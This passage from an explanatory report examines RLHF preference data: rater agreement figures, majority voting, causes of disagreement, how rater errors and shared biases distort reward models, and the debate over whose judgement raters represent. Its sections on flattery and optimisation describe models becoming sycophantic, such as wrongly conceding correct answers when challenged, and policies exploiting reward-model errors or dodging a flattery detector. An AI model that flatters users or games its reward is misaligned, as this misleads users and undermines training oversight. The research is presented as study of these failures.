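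### Reported agreement

The table shows rater agreement in several projects. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, as quadratic weighted kappas. For the other projects, the last column converts the raw agreement rate, assuming all options were equally likely. The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix.

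| Project | Who judged the same items | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story sentiment, 2019 | Two researchers | 4 | 62% ± 5 | 0.49 |
| Story sentiment, 2019 | A researcher and a rater | 4 | 44% ± 5 | 0.25 |
| Story sentiment, 2019 | Two raters | 4 | 38% ± 2 | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 4 | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | A researcher and a rater | 4 | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 |
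| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two raters | 4 | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, one subset | A researcher and a rater | 2 | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, one subset | Two researchers | 2 | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, training data | A researcher and a rater | 2 | 73% ± 3 | 0.46 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, training data | Two raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| WebGPT | A researcher and a rater | 2, plus ties | 74% | about 0.48 |
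| WebGPT | Two raters | 2, plus ties | 73% | about 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two screened raters | 2 (pairs) | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two unscreened raters | 2 (pairs) | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | A researcher and a rater | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |
| HelpSteer2 | Two raters | 5-point preference | – | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Two raters | 5-point preference | – | 0.268 |

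The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries as the rates of agreement between researchers and raters, but the appendix lists them as the rates between two raters. The appendix is probably right, because the researchers judged only a sample of 100 of the items that raters had judged, and the small margin of error on both figures suggests that they come from more data than that.

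If raters differed from researchers only in making more random mistakes, they should match a researcher more often than they match each other. They did so on sentiment, but on summaries they matched each other 46% of the time and a researcher 38% of the time. The raters may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, such as a liking for copied text, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could also explain the result.

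Later papers can add to the confusion about whose agreement was measured. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Bai and colleagues' 63% as agreement among raters, but they measured agreement between raters and researchers.

Agreement rates depend heavily on which summaries are compared. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 figure of 77% covers only pairs of summaries from one model, which they chose because researchers had judged the most pairs of that kind. They estimate 73% for the whole training set. Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient raters compared summaries written by the same policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient raters compared a model's summary with a human-written one. A falling agreement rate may therefore mean only that the summaries have become more alike.

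Bai and colleagues calculated their 63% from about 320 comparisons. They suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, their dataset included only comparisons in which the rater had expressed more than the weakest possible preference, and leaving out close calls should have made agreement easier.

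Researchers also treat ties differently when they calculate agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. On 80 pairs both raters state a preference, and their preferences match on 60. On the other 20, one rater declares a tie and the other doesn't. Stiennon and colleagues' rule excludes any pair where a rater was indifferent, which gives 75% agreement. WebGPT's rule counts a tie against a preference as half an agreement, which gives 70%. Counting those 20 pairs as disagreements gives 60%.

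The kappas for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref are hard to compare with the rest of the table because they take strength of preference into account. HelpSteer2's raters also scored each response separately, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the preferences from the differences in scores. They included responses with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out, so a kappa calculated from the public version would probably be higher.

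### What a majority vote adds

A developer can reduce the effect of individual mistakes by asking three people to judge each comparison and taking the majority choice. A simple model predicts how much this should help. Suppose that one summary in every pair is better, that every rater and researcher picks it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

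agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 72% of the time, p is about 0.83. A majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are:

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority is right about 92% of the time. The researcher is still right 83% of the time, so the two should agree on about 78% of comparisons (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons to test this on part of their training data. Taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the prediction. The model predicts about 81% agreement with five raters and only 83% with an unlimited number, because the researcher's own mistakes remain.

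The close match doesn't prove the assumptions, because some pairs are harder than others and people who discuss cases in a chat room don't make fully independent mistakes. But the result does rule out one simple alternative, that everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote wouldn't help, since three random choices are no better than one. The measured improvement therefore means that many of the raters' disagreements contained some information about what the researchers would choose.

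The model doesn't distinguish raters who made a mistake from raters who preferred the other summary. All the numbers would be the same if 83% of people genuinely preferred one summary in each pair and 17% preferred the other. In that case, a majority vote would predict the more common preference more reliably and discard the less common one. Majority voting also triples the cost of each comparison.

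Averaging can complicate comparisons between people and models too. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited through Prolific rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five ratings per response. Alpha was 0.320 between one person and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's model o3 and the human average. Averaging mostly removes the effects of each person's moods and mistakes, so a consistent model can match the average better than most individuals do.

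This doesn't show that o3 was better than the group, because the group's average was the standard. The researchers examined cases where o3 and the workers differed, tended to agree with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. A fairer test of o3 against a group would compare both with the average of a second group.

### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because one of them is careless, because the instructions are unclear, or because they want different things from an answer. A developer can replace a careless rater or clarify the instructions, but training two raters with different preferences to agree means choosing one preference over the other.

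Vague criteria caused some of the trouble with *BeaverTails*. The final guidelines count a false account of January 6th as safe, because the error doesn't concern personal safety, law or morality, but they count it as unsafe to tell someone that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine. A careful rater who hadn't been told this rule could easily classify the first answer as harmful misinformation.

Ziegler and colleagues also note that when each of four summaries has a different fault, a rater may know which are more accurate and which are better written but still not know which to choose. Honest raters will choose differently in such cases, so disagreement alone doesn't quickly identify dishonest ones.

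Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different responses, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of causes from 100 examples per dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new examples from each to check that they could apply the categories consistently.

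| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
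| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. In another example, a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server in the first person, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input.

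Refusals caused much more disagreement in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data. These prompts may also help explain its lower kappa.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They attributed more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, but they inferred these causes from reading the responses, without asking the raters. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a random click can look like a preference for shorter answers. They could have tested for this by applying the same categories to pairs on which raters agreed. If length differed just as often in those pairs, it would be a weak explanation for the disagreements.

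The selection of pairs also favours the researchers' conclusion. They left out pairs where everyone's preference was slight, and people are most likely to choose almost at random when they see little difference. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Disagreement between raters is especially hard to interpret when a response contains errors. One rater may have missed a mistake that another caught, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered. Asking raters to mark any errors before choosing a response would help to distinguish these cases.

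A developer could also show raters some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Careless raters would often contradict their earlier choices, while raters with a settled preference for short answers would usually repeat them. Raters who are self-consistent but keep disagreeing with each other may still be interpreting the instructions differently, so the developer would need to clarify the criteria and check whether the disagreement remains.

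## How rater errors and biases enter the reward model

Some choices in any preference dataset are mistakes. A rater may misread the question, lose concentration or click on the wrong answer, and such errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer. Raters can also share a habit, such as preferring long answers, that biases many choices in the same direction. The reward model learns from both as if they were real preferences, but a shared habit usually does more damage.

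### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that random slips reverse a fifth of all choices. A then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the recorded choices. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32), about 0.75, but A still has the higher score. More generally, if p is the share of careful raters who prefer A and e is the chance that a slip reverses a choice,

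observed share = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

If e is below one half, the answer that most careful raters prefer is also chosen more often in the recorded data. With enough comparisons, the reward model will learn the right order.

Suppose 30% of raters always pick the longer of two answers, and the rest judge carefully, with 60% of them preferring the shorter one. The shorter answer then gets only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the choices. A reward model trained on the careful raters alone would score the shorter answer 0.41 above the longer one, but a model trained on all the raters scores it 0.32 below. Collecting more choices from the same pool only strengthens the evidence for the wrong order. The longer answer scores higher whenever more than one in six raters always picks it.

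Majority voting reduces the effect of slips but makes a shared bias worse. Taking the majority choice of three raters increases A's share in the first example from 68% to 76%. In the second example, it cuts the shorter answer's share from 42% to 38%.

Slips can also distort a reward model if they are more common on some kinds of pair than on others. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, and 70% prefer a friendly answer to a cold one. Inaccuracies are hard to spot, so slips reverse 40% of the choices about accuracy but only 5% of those about friendliness. The accurate answer then gets 58% of the recorded choices and the friendly one 68%. Without slips, the reward model would learn a gap of 2.20 for accuracy and 0.85 for friendliness, but slips reduce these to 0.32 and 0.75. If the gaps can be added together, as the formula assumes, the model will score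 a friendly, inaccurate answer above a cold, accurate one.

### Allowing for error in training

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of random answers match the rater's real preference anyway, so this amounts to assuming that errors reverse 5% of choices. Given the 68% in the first example, their method would infer that 70% of careful raters prefer A, which makes the gap 0.85, still far short of 1.39. A developer who knew that errors actually reversed 20% of choices could calculate that exactly 80% of careful raters prefer A.

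In the length example, the same correction makes the scores slightly worse. It treats some of the choices for the shorter answer as slips, so the shorter answer scores 0.36 below the longer one instead of 0.32.

It is also crude to assume that raters make errors at the same rate on every comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a reversed label separately for each pair, based on the content and how the two responses relate to each other. This should help when mistakes are concentrated on one kind of pair, such as those with hard-to-spot inaccuracies. But if only one person has judged a pair, there is no direct way to tell whether an unusual choice was a mistake or a taste that few people share.

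Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimate that 20–40% of raters' choices are wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons. Figures like these can be too high if they count every disagreement with a reference judge as an error, because the judge makes mistakes too. For example, Bai and colleagues' raters disagreed with researchers on about 37% of comparisons. If both groups were equally likely to err and made their mistakes independently, each would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

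### Reversing choices on purpose

Researchers measure the effect of errors by corrupting a known share of the choices in a preference dataset and training on the result. Gao and colleagues trained a large model on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. They used a smaller model to generate pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, and the large model to choose between them. They then corrupted some of these choices, trained the smaller model on the resulting dataset with Direct Preference Optimization, and measured how often its outputs scored higher than those of the model they started from.

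Up to an error rate of about 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the choices were wrong, which fits the calculation above. At 50%, when the choices contained no information, training made the model slightly worse.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 10% and 50% of the choices in HH-RLHF and trained two sizes of reward model on them. Reversing 10% reduced the smaller model's accuracy on a clean test set by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of choices were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. (The formula predicts 22% for pairs on which careful raters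 split 80 to 20.)

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers made half of the training labels arbitrary, and their reward model's average score on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757. This is a milder test than reversing half of the labels, because an arbitrary label is sometimes right. Scores on the safety questions fell least, which the researchers suggest is because people's preferences about safety are clearer.

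The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether it matters which choices are wrong. Gao and colleagues found that errors spread evenly over all pairs and errors concentrated on close calls did similar harm at the same overall error rate. Wu found that reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. One likely reason is that Wu reversed every choice in the selected group. In Gao and colleagues' simulation of an uncertain rater, even the closest pair had at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so the close calls became uninformative but were not consistently reversed. Wu's experiment on close calls therefore resembles a shared bias more than ordinary uncertainty.

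Wu also found that errors made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean data to 0.29 when 30% of choices were wrong. The formula doesn't predict this, because random errors should weaken what the model learns about length and quality equally. A plausible explanation is that length is a simple pattern, which a model can still learn when the data is too noisy for it to learn subtler ones.

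*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing a fixed share of pairs at random as the standard test for methods meant to handle bad data. A method can pass this test and still learn a bias that raters share. Real human data can also look quite different from randomly reversed pairs. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 55% and 60% of human choices contradicted the true reward on two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The paper calls this noise, but random errors alone would not be expected to push the figure above 50%. Unless the result is due to a small sample, the raters were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward, much as people in the driving game tended to put driving quality above points earned.

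### Whether to remove doubtful choices

Stiennon and colleagues found no benefit from removing choices that might be wrong. They tried dropping choices that raters were unsure about and choices made by weaker raters, and report that filtering generally reduced the reward model's accuracy.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether raters hold stable preferences before training on their answers. It reports many signs that raters often don't. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

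They then tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

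The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the whole pool's average by only about 6.6 points. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The headline 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes out of about 150. If it combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of these verdicts might also have changed with any random half of the raters, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

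The measure of inconsistency is debatable too, because a rater who carefully separates innocent privacy questions from dangerous ones will look inconsistent, while one who considers every privacy prompt moderately harmful will look consistent. The careful rater will also give lower scores on average if most of the questions are innocent.

The two papers' results are compatible, partly because they measured different things. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models and tested how well the models predicted choices. Ghafouri and colleagues counted changed verdicts, which may be better or worse than the originals, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

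The raters' errors also differed between the two studies. Even Stiennon and colleagues' weakest raters usually agreed with the researchers, so discarding their choices lost information. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were more lenient as a group. Removing raters who lean in one direction shifts the result in the other, whether or not those raters were mistaken.

Stiennon and colleagues' test could also have missed a benefit of filtering, because it measured accuracy on choices made by their own raters. If those raters shared a bias, a filter that removed it from the training data would have made the reward model less accurate by this measure.

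Gao and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated on close calls, removing those pairs improved the trained model, even though it discarded more than half of the data. When errors were spread evenly, filtering didn't help because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. But they identified the close calls using the same scores that defined the right answer, and no developer has those scores in practice. They also had plenty of data, with four pairs for each of about 93,000 Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues had far fewer comparisons and relied on raters' stated confidence.

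Asking raters to explain their choices may not help identify bad choices. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. They failed to notice the switch 91% of the time. Wu takes this as evidence that the preferences are unstable. It is stronger evidence against trusting the explanations, because the participants made their choices before the switch.

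### Length

Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then tested how often other people preferred the edited versions and how often reward models scored them higher. Overall, people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, these rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model.

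People's preference for the edited version was 7.7 percentage points weaker when it was shorter, and the reward model's was 20.2 points weaker. The drop among people may not be a bias, since a shortened summary can lose something useful. The reward model's larger drop is harder to justify. It probably learned from the raters' choices that longer summaries tend to be better, then applied this too broadly.

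The policy learned to write longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people's preference for its summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. The researchers had limited the problem in advance by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, whereas a chatbot's answers vary in length much more.

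Wu's results suggest that reward models rely more on length when the data is noisy. Reducing raters' random errors may therefore also reduce this reliance, even if raters' opinion of long answers stays the same.

### Flattery

Models trained on human preferences often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

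To see whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A simple statistical model that predicted the human choice from these features was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

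But agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It covered three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where visitors to a website vote on responses) and Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries). The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

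| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreeing is often appropriate. This fits the HH-RLHF data reasonably well but not the Chatbot Arena data, where the preference was strongest when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, perhaps because someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend doesn't want to hear that the friend was partly right.

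Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in it. The three datasets can't settle whether this is true, since they also differ in raters, prompts and instructions.

Replacing raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They trained a small model on rubrics that emphasised these values and compared it with models trained on rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

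### Confident tone

Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer in more and less assertive styles, and found that raters tended to notice fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

Sharma and colleagues found something similar for flattery. People and reward models usually preferred a truthful correction to a response that confirmed the user's mistake, but they sometimes chose the confirming response when it was well written and convincing.

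A bias toward confident answers is harder to correct than a bias toward long ones. A developer can count words and adjust for length, but confidence is a fault only when the answer is wrong or uncertain. Telling raters to reward humility can also overcorrect, as it seems to have done with InstructGPT. Giving raters a way to check facts addresses the problem more directly, because they depend less on how an answer sounds.

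### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

Raters' habits might seem harmless if they change only a few choices in a hundred. But the policy is trained to find outputs with high scores, so it can exploit a small difference again and again. If training with the penalty described earlier reaches its ideal end point, the policy's probability of giving output y is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

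A smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, lets the policy move further from the starting model π₀.

In the length example, the reward model scored the longer answer 0.32 higher, although careful raters preferred the shorter one. If the starting model gives long answers 20% of the time and all long answers have the same advantage, their share rises to 26% with β at 1, to 86% with β at 0.1, and to over 99% with β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. Real training doesn't fully reach the optimum this calculation assumes, and answers also differ in other ways. But the calculation shows how a 58 to 42 split among raters can lead the policy to give long answers almost every time. Training would exaggerate a correct preference just as much.

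Shapira and colleagues worked out when this process increases flattery. With light optimisation, flattery increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. With heavier optimisation, the best-scoring responses matter most, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase flattery even if the average flattering answer scores badly. The effect also depends on the starting model, because training has little flattery to amplify if that model almost never agrees with false claims.

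They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they used a model to generate 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. They then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of several ordinary responses. Choosing from more responses made agreement with the user more common on questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the others.

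This helps to explain why some kinds of flattery increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the length example, subtracting 0.32 from every long answer would keep the share of long answers at 20%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect this agreement during training, and the policy may learn to get around a poor detector, for example by endorsing the user's view indirectly. The researchers proved that their correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not test it in training.

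Random errors also become a problem under optimisation. A reward model trained on limited, noisy data scores some answers too high and others too low, and a policy optimised for the highest score tends to find the ones scored too high. If the errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the highest-scoring answer's apparent advantage is error.

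Wu trained reward models on corrupted data and used them to pick the best of up to 64 responses. In an extreme case, with half of the choices reversed, the selected responses were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the original data. The corrupted model's own scores for the selected responses still rose with the number of responses, because the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are meaningless.

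### Auditing a preference dataset

A developer can look for these problems before training a policy. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited HH-RLHF and an open reward model trained on it. They also had a version of the model from before this training, so they could examine what the data had changed.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features and estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score. Before training on the raters' choices in HH-RLHF, the model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher. The training also reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81.

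After training, the reward model's choice still differed from the human choice on 26% of pairs. On 8% of pairs, the two matched before training but not after. Even a perfect reward model would differ from raters whose choices were in the minority, so these mismatches aren't necessarily a sign of failure.

Revel and colleagues then compared the raters' choices on these pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of which response was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. The researchers think that errors and ambiguity in the human data explain part of this difference. The two models may also make the same mistakes, since both were trained on large amounts of similar text.

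Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often raters rewarded agreement separately for valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing the data if the examples with invalid claims would teach the reward model to favor agreeing with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases that depend on the rater's state and that an analysis of the responses alone could miss.

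Some problems turn up only when a person reads the data. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings, went unnoticed for months until somebody inspected the examples by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A developer could also take pairs like those in HH-RLHF where both models disagreed with the raters, and have several new people judge them without seeing the original choice. If most of the new judges agree with the models, the original choice was probably a mistake, but if they agree with the original rater, the models fail to capture something that people care about.

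## Whose judgement the raters stand for

When a rater and a researcher prefer different answers, a developer has to decide whose choice should shape the reward model. A doctor can settle whether a dose of medicine is safe, but no expert can settle whether a chatbot should sound cheerful or refuse to discuss an election. The right person to ask about such questions depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters might have.

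### Extension, evidence and authority

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A choice the designers would not have made is a mistake, and the designers can overrule it.

Raters in the role of evidence know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or a community's views, such as which words its members find offensive.

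Raters in the role of authority decide on behalf of the public, and their choice counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single rater lacks this standing, but a random or representative group might have it if the developer agrees to follow its decisions.

The table shows what each role requires, according to Coyne.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine judgements |
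|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels and agreement between raters | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters who gave each answer |
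| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A voting rule that people can accept as fair |

Suppose 30 out of 100 raters find a joke offensive. If they are extending the designers' judgement, the right answer is whatever the designers would say, and the split shows that some raters misunderstood the designers. If they are supplying evidence about a community, the 30% is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it. If they hold authority, the majority may be entitled to decide, or the decision may instead follow a rule that protects the minority.

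Agreement with the researchers is a sound test for raters who are meant to extend the researchers' own judgement. If the raters are meant to represent the public, the same test removes people whose views differ from the researchers'. Suppose half of the public would match the researchers on 85% of contested items and the other half on 65%. A test of 40 such items with a 75% pass mark would admit about 97% of the first half and 12% of the second. An evenly split pool would become 89% to 11%, and the researchers would see only that agreement had risen.

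### Do real projects mix the roles?

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, and its researchers say much the same: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases, so it made sense to screen candidates for agreement with their own judgements.

Ouyang and colleagues also list other people whose preferences shaped the model. The raters expressed their own preferences while doing a paid job. Customers chose the prompts, and their preferences may have differed from those of the people who would use their products. Most of these customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right one to ask, and they think a system can't be aligned with everyone's preferences at once.

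Bai and colleagues instead say of "helpful" and "harmless" that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", a passage that Coyne quotes. Coyne classes this as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues chose raters for the sophistication of their conversations, which might indicate good judgement.

Coyne argues that both projects also include steps that belong to another role and work against the main one, but some of the examples are weak. InstructGPT's researchers scored their screening test on sensitive text against their own labels, as extension requires, yet Coyne takes the test as a sign that they wanted independent evidence. Coyne also thinks the instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" would leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. The instructions go on to define all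 three terms, with examples and rules for trading them off. Bai and colleagues used their Slack channel mainly to check on pay and hear about problems, though Coyne says they discussed hard cases with raters there.

Both projects contain better examples. Under InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, raters decide borderline cases by which output they would rather receive, which invites a personal preference after two pages of company guidance. During screening, candidates also reported which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. Coyne's account allows for this, since designers may want their model to respect what a community finds offensive, but then members of that community should have supplied the test's correct answers. Bai and colleagues left "harmless" open but told raters that lying isn't helpful. They also describe their raters' 63% agreement with researchers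 as poor, although people free to interpret the terms had no reason to match the researchers.

The charge of mixed roles is therefore fair, but how much harm the mixing does is uncertain. Coyne suggests that confusion about the role may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to different roles and giving them all the same pairs of answers. Rewording the question had only small effects in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, but that game had a fixed scoring system, and there is none for judging offensive jokes.

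Coyne also worries about responsibility. A company might say that the public chose its model's behaviour when it had in fact screened raters for agreement with its staff. The company would then appear to share the blame for any harm while keeping all the control.

### Who the raters were

Two early OpenAI projects asked their raters about themselves in voluntary, anonymous surveys.

| | Summarisation project, 2020 | InstructGPT |
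|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 |
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Largest age groups | 20–29 (43%), then 30–39 and 40–49 (24% each) | 25–34 (47%), then 18–24 (26%) |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | 85% | 89% |

These percentages are based on very few people. The 45% and 30% in the 2020 survey are probably nine Americans and six Filipinos, and InstructGPT's 22% is probably four people. Fewer than half of InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters answered its survey. The surveys also don't weight raters by how many judgements they made, and a few raters can supply much of a dataset, as they did for WebGPT.

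Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. The reported nationalities match this description only if Bangladeshis count as Southeast Asian. The Bangladeshi raters may well have identified that way, because the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category and more than half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian.

Nobody in either survey was 65 or older, and nearly everyone had a degree. The published results don't cover religion, politics or income, which could matter more than nationality when a rater judges an answer about abortion or taxes. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledge that their team did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. They kept the team small so they could communicate closely with raters working full-time. That is a good reason if the raters' role is extension,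 but not if they have one of the other roles.

### Would other raters have chosen differently?

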